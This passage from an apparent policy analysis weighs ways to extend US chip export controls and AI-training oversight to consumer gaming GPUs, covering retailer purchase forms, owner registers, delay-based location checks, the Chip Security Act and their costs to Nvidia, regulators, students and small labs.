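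The form closely follows advice that BIS gave sellers of advanced chips in May 2025. That advice, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), recommends paperwork that includes the customer's contact details, the intended use, the name of any separate end user, the delivery and installation addresses, and a signed certification. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) also links the form to federal guidance but finds no sign that the government requires it.

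BIS wrote the guidance mainly with companies and data centers in mind. BIS suggests checking when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its data center has enough power and cooling. It also lists a home address with no other place of use as a warning sign, but only if the customer orders more chips than one person would plausibly need. The guidance doesn't address the ordinary case of a person taking home one RTX 5090.

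Micro Center still has a reason to ask buyers to sign a form. Selling a card to someone in California isn't an export, so the shop needs no license. But a seller may not make a sale if it knows the buyer is about to break the export rules, and BIS warns exporters against deliberately staying ignorant. A signed form helps the shop show that it asked. It could also help prosecutors, who must prove in a criminal export case that the defendant broke the law willfully. A smuggler who has signed a page headed "No export" will find it harder to claim ignorance.

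### What the form can't do about resale

Accounts differ on whether the promise lets an owner resell the card at all. *RTX 5090 Buyer Asked To Sign A Resale Loyalty Pledge* (Kotzer, 2026) describes a promise not to resell the card or give it away. In TechSpot's account, the promise covers only resale or transfer that takes the card out of the country. This narrower version is more sensible, since a shop has little interest in stopping a gamer from selling an old card to a neighbor. Kotzer also found the penalty for breaking the promise unclear.

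In either version, the promise binds only the person who signed it. TechSpot asks what happens if the owner sells the card years later and the buyer sends it abroad, or if someone steals the card and sends it abroad. The shop would have no record of either event.

The form also wouldn't help investigators trace a card found in Shenzhen back to its sale, because Micro Center doesn't record the serial number. Jornal 24 Horas makes this serious criticism. Investigators could still match a buyer's name against customs records or a list of suspects. Adding the serial number would take seconds, but it would help less with cards that have passed through a conversion workshop. Once a workshop moves a chip to a new board, the serial number on the original box and board no longer identifies it, so the record would also need the identifier stored in the chip itself.

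A purchase limit might be more effective than a promise. In the thread TechSpot used as its source, some customers said Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. The shop's earlier system evidently had gaps. In *I Need To Vent...Please MC Help Us*, a post on Micro Center's forum, a customer complained that a man in the queue, reportedly buying his fifth RTX 5090, photographed his purchase voucher and listed the card for resale before he had entered the store.

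A smuggler who wants as much training speed as 100 H200s needs about 470 RTX 5090s, which cost about $3.3 million at $7,000 each. If every shop enforced a limit of one card per person, the smuggler would have to recruit 470 buyers, any of whom might talk. Paying each buyer $200 would add only 3% to the cost, so the difficulty would be organizing that many people without being noticed. But the limit wouldn't work if only one chain enforced it, because the smuggler could buy from other shops, online sellers or people who already own a card.

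An earlier sales restriction in Japan had the same weakness. A shop in Osaka put up a notice that it would sell RTX 5090s and RTX 5080s only for use in Japan. PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is only selling RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 GPUs* notes that a resident could buy a card and hand it to someone outside. The shop was probably worried about tourists buying up its stock, not about export law.

Card makers and distributors are better placed than shops to notice large diversions, since they handle cards by the pallet. After reports of many MSI-branded RTX 5090s in China, MSI denied involvement and promised to strengthen "channel management and product traceability", OC3D reported in *MSI denies involvement in HUGE Chinese RTX 5090 imports*. MSI didn't explain how it would do this. If it recorded which distributor received each serial number, investigators could use a few cards recovered in China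 to work out where a whole shipment had left the legal trade, without collecting gamers' home addresses.

BIS has also imposed its compulsory checks on large businesses. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule that requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any Chinese ownership. The rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. BIS did not name American retailers among the businesses that must make these checks.

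### A register of owners

To try to solve the resale problem, a register would require each new owner to report the card. The first sale would be the easiest to record, because the shop already deals with the buyer and could send the buyer's name and the chip's identifier to an authority, as car dealers do. For cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, this would have meant roughly half a million entries worldwide in 2025. Nvidia has about 89% of the desktop graphics card market, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026). It also makes both gaming cards known to be over the limit, so the authority would need identifiers from only one chip company.

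Second-hand sales of graphics cards would be harder to track than sales of used cars. A car needs a license plate, and police can see it on the road, so a buyer who fails to register it risks a fine whenever they drive it. A graphics card sits inside a closed case in someone's home. The seller gains nothing from filing a form, and the buyer can use the card just as well without one.

A registry of gaming cards would become less accurate with each resale if some sellers failed to report. If 70% of sellers report a sale and nobody fills in missing entries later, a card that has been sold twice has only a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of being registered to its current owner. Smuggled cards would be overrepresented among the missing ones, because smugglers are the least likely to file the form.

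The authority could require online marketplaces to report sales of listed cards, which would cover many honest sellers. These reports would still miss cash sales between strangers, gifts, and cards taken abroad in luggage. A missing entry would rarely prove wrongdoing, since most would come from people who forgot or had never heard of the rule.

People already own two to four million of these cards. Shops may have old receipts for some of them, but those identify only the first buyer. To find the current owners, an authority would have to ask them to come forward, and either offer a reward or threaten a penalty. For example, Nvidia could require registration for driver updates. The technology exists, since its older companion program for gaming cards required users to log in. But a card keeps working with an old driver, and a skilled buyer can modify a new one to remove the requirement.

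This problem would shrink as older cards go out of use. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecasts 193 million cards in use in 2030, which equals a little over four years of shipments at the 2025 rate. Expensive cards probably stay in use longer than average, but a register that began in 2027 could include the first owners of most cards in use by the early 2030s. Many RTX 4090s would never appear on it, and although they would be old by then, a warehouse full of them could still train a small model.

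Even a perfect register would show only who owns each card, not what it is used for. If a volunteer lets a training network use their RTX 5090, the register entry stays the same.

### Measuring distance by delay

Features in the chip could answer a different question, namely where the card is now. The best-known method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

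1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature shows that this particular chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. In optical fiber, signals travel about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways:

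greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts the key and lets another computer answer.

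Home connections make the location estimate less precise. If Wi-Fi and the local network add 20 milliseconds, the possible distance grows by 2,000 km. The method could still tell Los Angeles from Shanghai, which is more than 10,000 km away, but not Hanoi from Shenzhen, which is about 850 km away. It would work best where diversion to China requires a long journey, and worst in the neighboring countries where a card could cross the border by truck.

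Missed check-ins are a bigger problem for gaming cards than for data center chips. A data center normally runs its GPUs around the clock, so a chip that stops responding is worth investigating. A gaming PC is switched off for most of the day, and an old card may sit unused for years. If only 1% of three million cards failed to respond in a given month, the authority would have 30,000 leads, almost all of them innocent. It could require cards to stop working unless they report regularly, but that would be a much harsher measure and would penalize people who play offline.

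Verifying a chip's location also doesn't show who controls it. A chip could be correctly located in Singapore while being used by the local office of a Chinese company, a customer that still needs a license according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A card in Ohio used in an unreported training run would pass every location check, so the method is far more useful for export control than for monitoring training.

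In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that would let data center operators check the location and condition of their GPUs. It uses security features that verify a chip's identity, which Nvidia supports on data center chips but not on GeForce cards. A driver update could probably add some form of location check to gaming cards, but a determined owner could remove it, as the Tsinghua team removed other locks. A stronger version would need new hardware.

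Features that measure how much AI work a chip does are further off. Ansari describes a design that would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each allowing only a set amount of computation without fresh permission. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had such features. Over that period, five and a half to eight years in total, new gaming cards would lack them. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed its counters to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them.

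### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill that month. Cotton's bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered products before their export or transfer within a foreign country. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a product had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also study stronger security features and could require them later.

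The text defined covered products by their entries on the export control list, not by whether the maker sells them for data centers. This definition included the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and finished computers that contain a covered chip. It excluded the RTX 5080 and Nvidia's capped gaming cards for China. As a result, an RTX 5090 going to a gamer in Germany would need location verification, while an RTX 5090D V2 going to Shanghai would not.

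The bill applied to exports, so Nvidia could have kept selling cards without the feature in the United States, but a company that makes one chip for the whole world would probably put the feature in all of them. Older cards are a harder problem because the bill also covered transfers within a foreign country. BIS defines such a transfer as a change of end use or end user, so a strict reading could cover a German gamer who sells a used RTX 4090 to a friend. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting consumer cards or by applying the duty only to chips made after a certain date.

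Nvidia objected strongly to built-in controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden way into a chip, or a switch that disables it, would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against a delay measurement, which only requires the chip to respond to a query. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist anything that makes foreign customers nervous, and its optional software suggests that it objects more to being forced to include location checks than to the checks themselves.

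At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Beijing had other reasons to discourage Nvidia's products, but buyers in other countries could also worry that a foreign government might one day use a tracking feature for more than checking a chip's location.

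### The mining limiter

Nvidia's mining limiter was an earlier attempt to control what people do with gaming cards after they buy them. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. That February Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, then the main cryptocurrency mined on GPUs. It offered miners a separate product line without display outputs. In May it extended the limiter to new versions of several faster cards, and by the autumn nearly all the desktop gaming cards it shipped in that generation had it.

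The limiter's effect on supply is hard to isolate. Cards kept selling far above list price through 2021, so the limiter didn't end the shortage, though the shortage might have been worse without it. Pandemic demand and a lack of chips were also keeping prices up. Prices fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value, and that September Ethereum stopped using mining.

Nvidia's limit on mining speed didn't last long. Within weeks of launching the RTX 3060, the first limited card, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit. Outside programmers recovered part of the lost speed during 2021, and by May 2022 widely available mining software restored all of it. That was about 15 months after the first limited card launched, and less for the later ones.

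A similar delay could be worth having in AI, where a chip loses much of its value in a few years. But AI training is harder to detect than mining. The mining limiter only had to recognize one unusual calculation, whereas games and AI training both use matrix multiplication. That may be why Nvidia slowed all AI work on the RTX 5090D instead of trying to detect training. Location verification doesn't have to recognize any calculation, and a successful attack on it could also affect fewer cards. Once programmers had beaten the mining limiter, every miner could download the workaround, but if each chip has its own secret key, extracting one key defeats the check on only one card.

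## What would wider rules cost, and what would they gain?

Wider rules would help most against companies that buy thousands of cards, and for those buyers workstation cards matter more than gaming cards. The burden would be greatest if the rules reached the millions of people who own a single gaming card. Two of the main papers on governing AI hardware favor hardware rules in general but would exempt consumer cards. Their arguments for the exemption are fairly strong for one large buyer but weaker for a network of volunteers.

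### The case for extending the rules

A company that can't buy the best chips has a reason to buy more of the weaker ones. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted this response to export controls, although they argue for exempting consumer hardware. If they are right, keeping data center GPUs out of China makes gaming cards more attractive there, and a government that tightens controls only on data center GPUs wastes part of its effort.

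The United States still lets exporters seek licenses to sell some data center GPUs to China. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau must stay below half of what American customers receive, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Gaming cards would matter much more if the United States ended these licenses and caught more smugglers.

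A stronger argument is that any exempt class of product attracts manufacturers and buyers. The best evidence is the RTX PRO 5500. Nvidia built it to fit under the limits for chips not meant for data centers, and three Chinese companies then ordered more than three million of them. But BIS could restrict that card without restricting gaming cards. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 GB of memory and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so a memory limit between the two would cover the workstation card but no unmodified Nvidia gaming card.

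A lower limit would also create a new class of exempt chips just below it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how American controls grew within about two years from a narrow list of products for China into a plan to regulate large data centers worldwide. Ball thinks the original decision may have been wise, but that it committed the government to closing one gap after another. Gaming cards could be the next gap, followed by cheaper gaming cards.

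The last argument for acting soon is that nobody can recall cards once people own them. If people buy half a million RTX 5090s a year, each year of delay adds cards with the combined training speed of about 100,000 H100s. Nearly all of those cards go to separate homes, and exporting them to China already requires a license, so delay mostly matters to a government that wants to oversee training within its own borders. The sales to China that can't be reversed are of cards below the limit, which exporters can ship there freely.

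### Privacy and power

Sastry and 18 colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutions think governments can use computing power to make AI safer. But the first safeguard they propose is to exclude small-scale AI computing from regulation. They estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, so rules that cover only those chips affect very few people.

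They worry about privacy because people now do much of their work, reading and politics on computers, so a record of someone's computing can reveal a lot about them. How far this applies to gaming cards depends on the rule. An export license contains no information about American gamers. A register of owners would list the homes that contain a card selling for more than $7,000, though it wouldn't show what anyone computes. Sastry and colleagues warn that large collections of data about computing hardware would attract bad actors, and burglars could use this register to choose which homes to rob.

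Monitoring built into the chip would intrude much further. Ball argues that hardware able to check AI computations for misuse would be a government-mandated security flaw, and at worst would let officials watch all AI work on those chips. As a precedent, Ball cites the Chinese hack of American telephone networks, which exploited a wiretap system that US law requires.

Ball also expects monitoring to push some AI use underground, onto consumer hardware that can already run sophisticated models. Supporters of wider rules could use this prediction to argue for covering gaming cards, since people with something to hide would move to them if only data center chips had monitors. Putting monitors in gaming cards too would make that move harder, but it would also put the security flaw in ordinary homes.

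Sastry and colleagues' other main concern is concentrated power. They write that control over computing is fairly widely distributed today, and that a government able to allocate it could suppress dissent or fall under the influence of large companies. This argument is especially strong for gaming cards, which are spread across millions of owners, while about a dozen companies own enough hardware to train a frontier model. Requiring permission to use gaming cards would centralize control over the least concentrated part of the supply. Export licensing would do this much less because it doesn't restrict what people do with cards at home.

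All this assumes that officials can tell consumer computing from frontier computing. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million at cloud prices, more than any consumer, university lab or start-up would spend. But volunteers who already own the cards can share the cost. A run of that size would take about 230,000 RTX 4090s running for 100 days. Each card would use at most 1,080 kilowatt-hours, so its owner would pay at most about $180 for electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for the whole run would cost about $40 million.

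Sastry and colleagues wrote that nothing fundamental prevents people from linking many gaming GPUs, though they considered massively decentralized training technically infeasible in 2024. Volunteers have since trained models of up to 72.7 billion parameters, which weakens that judgment. It still has some support, because Pluralis-8B, the best-documented run with gaming cards, used about a three-thousandth of 10²⁶ operations and got most of its computing power from other hardware.

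If consumer and frontier computing become hard to separate, Sastry and colleagues expect governments to rely more on tools other than hardware rules. They also want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year, which would regularly test any exemption for gaming cards.

### Would anyone notice a stockpile?

Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion in their design for an international system to govern AI chips. They would exempt consumer GPUs only if governments stop any one actor from stockpiling the cards and make reasonable efforts to limit their usefulness for large-scale computing.

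They argue that intelligence agencies and data center inspectors would quickly detect a government or large company using consumer cards on a large scale. No such inspections exist today, but big purchases have been hard to hide. Reporters learned of the RTX PRO 5500 orders before Nvidia had delivered many cards, and photographs of one Chinese workshop's piles of RTX 4090s appeared on social media. But detection is only useful if someone can act on it, and Washington can't stop a purchase that its own rules allow.

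Aarne and Petrie add that there are probably too few consumer GPUs for a stockpiler to hide among ordinary buyers. That depends on what the stockpiler wants to train. Matching the computation used for Grok 4 in one year would take about 250,000 RTX 5090s, roughly half of estimated worldwide sales in 2025, and buying that many would empty shops and push up prices. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, would take only about 500 cards for a year, or one in every thousand sold, which nobody would notice from sales figures.

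A volunteer network doesn't need to buy any cards, so the argument about stockpiling doesn't apply to it. About 2,300 owners of RTX 4090s could supply the computation for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 100 days if they kept their cards running. That is about 0.1% of the people who own cards above the control limit, and none of them would have made an unusual purchase. Officials could still notice an open network because it has to recruit, but that isn't the reason Aarne and Petrie give.

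Aarne and Petrie address volunteers elsewhere, writing that training very powerful models across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. They mean powerful relative to the best models of the time. Volunteer training runs are so far behind the leading companies' that this claim looks likely to hold for now, but it has little bearing on models well below the frontier. For those, they count on the companies and governments with the most computing power to stay ahead and use their better models to improve defenses.

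That defense may not work against specialized models. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A few hundred gaming cards could do as much in 100 days. A biological model of that size might be dangerous even if its general abilities were far below the frontier. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need other policies for such models, because no practical hardware rule could reliably cover such small amounts of computing.

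Aarne and Petrie then argue that people with a few gaming cards would be unlikely to obtain powerful models to run or adapt, because the proposed system would protect those models. But today, companies publish many capable models for anyone to download. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The availability of such models weakens Aarne and Petrie's premise but hardly helps the case for wider rules, because someone who needs only one GPU would be below any cluster limit and could buy a card lawfully.

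Finally, Aarne and Petrie think that if small amounts of computing did prove dangerous, it would by then be impractical to recall existing cards, so restricting new sales would do little. This argument is convincing if the goal is to stop midsized training runs altogether. The two million or more cards already above the limit could in principle do about 3,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every year, so even a complete ban on new sales would leave plenty of hardware for a long time.

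The same argument is weaker for China. Chinese AI companies can use only the cards that reach them, and they need new ones to keep up with rivals, so restricting new sales could hold them back even though old cards stay in use.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that the benefits of restricting consumer GPUs would probably not justify the administrative costs and the loss of trade and access to computing. They put no figures on those costs.

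### What Nvidia would lose

Nvidia's gaming business brought in $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. That was 7.5% of Nvidia's total revenue of $57.0 billion. A year later, quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the other $8.2 billion as "Edge Computing", so gaming was at most about 7% of the total.

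These figures don't show how much gaming revenue comes from China. If China accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's gaming revenue, a complete ban would cost the company about $4.3 billion a year at the 2025 rate, or roughly 2% of its total revenue. Lowering the limit a little would cost much less, because Nvidia could sell slower versions, as it has before.

The workstation cards involve far more money. The three big Chinese companies' orders for the RTX PRO 5500 are worth over $35 billion, about two years of Nvidia's gaming revenue at the 2025 rate. Even if Nvidia fills only a small part of those orders, it has a strong reason to fight any rule that covers the cards. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center computing in China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026, so cards outside the data center category may be among the few products it can still count on selling there.

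A ban could also help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Ball argues that export controls have already encouraged China to invest more in its own chips, and that further controls would add to the incentive. If millions of Chinese gamers couldn't legally buy Nvidia cards, Chinese GPU designers would have a large market in which to improve their products.

### More work for BIS

BIS enforces the chip rules on a budget that IAPS put at $191 million in 2024. IAPS described the bureau as understaffed and dependent on outdated tools. The following year, Ball found that Congress had still not given the bureau the money it needed and might cut its budget. Any staff who review gaming cards would have less time to trace H100 servers.

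The extra work would depend more on the number of orders than on the number of cards, because an exporter gives notice once per purchase order, before the first shipment. If a lower limit brought another two million cards a year into the notice procedure, and the average order covered 1,000 cards, BIS and the other agencies would receive 2,000 more notices a year, or about eight every working day, each with a 25-day deadline. The $32 million budget increase BIS had requested would come to $16,000 for each of these notices, so a modest extension for China should be affordable if Congress funds it.

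Notices are more useful if they reveal what the buyer is building. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also known as the AI Diffusion Rule, asked exporters for a card's memory speed and the total computing power of any cluster it would join. Exporters also had to list what the same buyer had received approval for in the past 12 months, which makes it harder to hide a large purchase by splitting it into small ones. The bureau expected the extra information to speed up its reviews and let it approve more notices at the first stage. A notice procedure like this would distinguish a gaming distributor from an AI company better than a speed limit can.

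### Did the Diffusion Rule cover gaming PCs?

In January 2025, Nvidia complained that the Diffusion Rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". The rule's text partly supports this claim. It created a worldwide license requirement for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, and for computers that contain them. As written, the rule would have required a license to export a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 to Germany.

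In practice, the exporter could have shipped it without applying for a license. In the same rule, BIS extended an existing license exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, to nearly every country for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, with no advance notice required. The exception left out China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, along with companies based in them. The word "mainstream" is also an exaggeration, because Valve's 2025 surveys found an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 in little more than 1% of players' computers.

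The rule would still have created some new work. Selling an RTX 4090 to a German customer had not usually required a license, but now the seller would have had to confirm that the sale met the exception's conditions. One condition was that the buyer must not belong to a Chinese company, and a small computer shop might struggle to find out who ultimately owns a business customer. But sellers already had to check this under the existing rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security described as requiring notice before a seller used an exception to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country.

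Another exception in the rule allowed each customer outside China and the other embargoed countries to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, an amount BIS said posed no significant national security risk. That equals about 4,000 RTX 5090s, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would require registration at 38 of them. The two limits serve different purposes, since BIS was worried about frontier models and MIRI also wants to halt much smaller training runs.

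BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect, and exporters still had to weigh the risk of ignoring it. Large companies can pay lawyers to assess that risk. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that American export rules had already grown by most of a thousand pages in 30 months.

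### Shops, students, artists and small labs

The staff time shops would need depends mainly on how many models the rule covered. If a form like Micro Center's takes ten minutes of staff time, half a million sales a year would take about 83,000 hours, or about 40 full-time employees worldwide. Using the form for all of the roughly 45 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2025 would take about 3,750 employees, and buyers would spend the same amount of time on it. With a fixed limit of 4,800, the rule would cover more cards as ordinary models get faster, so the staff time would slowly rise from the first figure toward the second.

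Students would notice buyer checks more than cluster rules, since most own only one card. A Chinese student in California who takes a PC with an RTX 5090 home to China is exporting a controlled product, even if the student only plays games on it. Under a register, students would also have to fill out a form whenever they sold a card. Caps on AI speed would do students more harm. Nvidia's RTX 5090D shows that a cap can limit AI speed without hurting gamers, but students who use gaming cards to learn machine learning would get a slower card for roughly the same price.

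Artists need fast graphics cards to render images and animation, and many also use AI tools to clean up or enlarge them. A freelancer with two cards would fall below every proposed cluster limit, but MIRI's draft treaty might require a studio with 50 RTX 4090s to move them to a monitored facility. Artists who work with large files could not easily use the cards remotely over a slow connection.

Small research labs could lose the most because they use gaming cards for the work the rules would target. The Tsinghua team couldn't get Nvidia's newest data center chips. Labs elsewhere may be allowed to buy an H100 but unable to afford the $25,000 price, and they can start with a single gaming card for less than a third of that. A rule based only on cluster size would also cover volunteer science projects such as Folding@home.

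### Comparing the five extensions

The table compares the five ways to extend the rules. The number of people affected is based on regulators keeping the limit at 4,800 TPP, unless the row lists a different limit.

| Extension | Aim | People affected | Likely effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider export licensing (lower limit or fewer exceptions) | deny cards to China | card makers, distributors and Chinese gamers | fewer and more expensive cards for large Chinese buyers | makers design cards just below the new limit |
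| Buyer checks | deny cards to China | distributors, shops and people who buy the fastest cards | exposes some bulk orders and gives investigators leads | shops lose track of the card once the buyer resells it |
| Register of owners | mostly oversight of training | two to four million owners, and more each year | identifies the first owners of new cards | shows who owns a card but not how they use it |
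| Registration of clusters or training runs | oversight of training | organizers of networks, data centers, and some studios, cafés and labs | reaches networks that recruit openly | misses small groups that stay hidden |
| Features built into the chip | mostly denial | everyone who buys a new card | makes new cards harder to divert or slower at AI | doesn't cover old cards, and owners can remove software locks |

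### Keeping cards from China

If the aim is to deny China computing power for AI, a lower limit for gaming cards would probably achieve little. Suppose Chinese customers bought a million RTX 5080s a year and 5% of them ended up with AI companies. Those 50,000 cards would equal about 11,400 H100s by TPP, or 0.4% of the roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for the whole country. The other 950,000 buyers would lose a gaming card. The 5% share is a guess, but even at 20%, the cards going to AI companies would equal less than 2% of the national total.

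Three million RTX PRO 5500s could equal up to 900,000 H100s. Covering workstation cards would therefore deny China far more computing power than covering slower gaming cards, and it would affect professionals and companies more than gamers. It would also cost Nvidia far more and might lead Beijing to retaliate.

Better enforcement for cards already above the limit would bring more benefit for the burden it imposes than wider rules would. Distributors handle these cards in bulk and already need permission to ship them to China, so stricter checks on large orders would affect few honest buyers. The checks could still miss smugglers who buy one card at a time.

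### Overseeing volunteer training

Tracking cards would help oversight much less, because almost every entry in a register would be irrelevant. An official would learn more from one report by the organizer of a volunteer network.

Such a report would also cost very little, since only a handful of companies run these networks. It would miss networks that are hidden or have no organizer, but so would an owner register. On-chip monitoring might help, but it would work only on new cards and would weaken privacy and security in the ways Ball describes.

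Sastry and colleagues would reserve preventive controls for cases where the harm could be too large to compensate afterward. The known volunteer training runs don't yet meet that test, because they have produced models much weaker than those anyone can download from a company. A specialized biological model could meet it with far less computing power. In that case, officials would learn more from the project's training data and purpose than from a list of graphics card owners.
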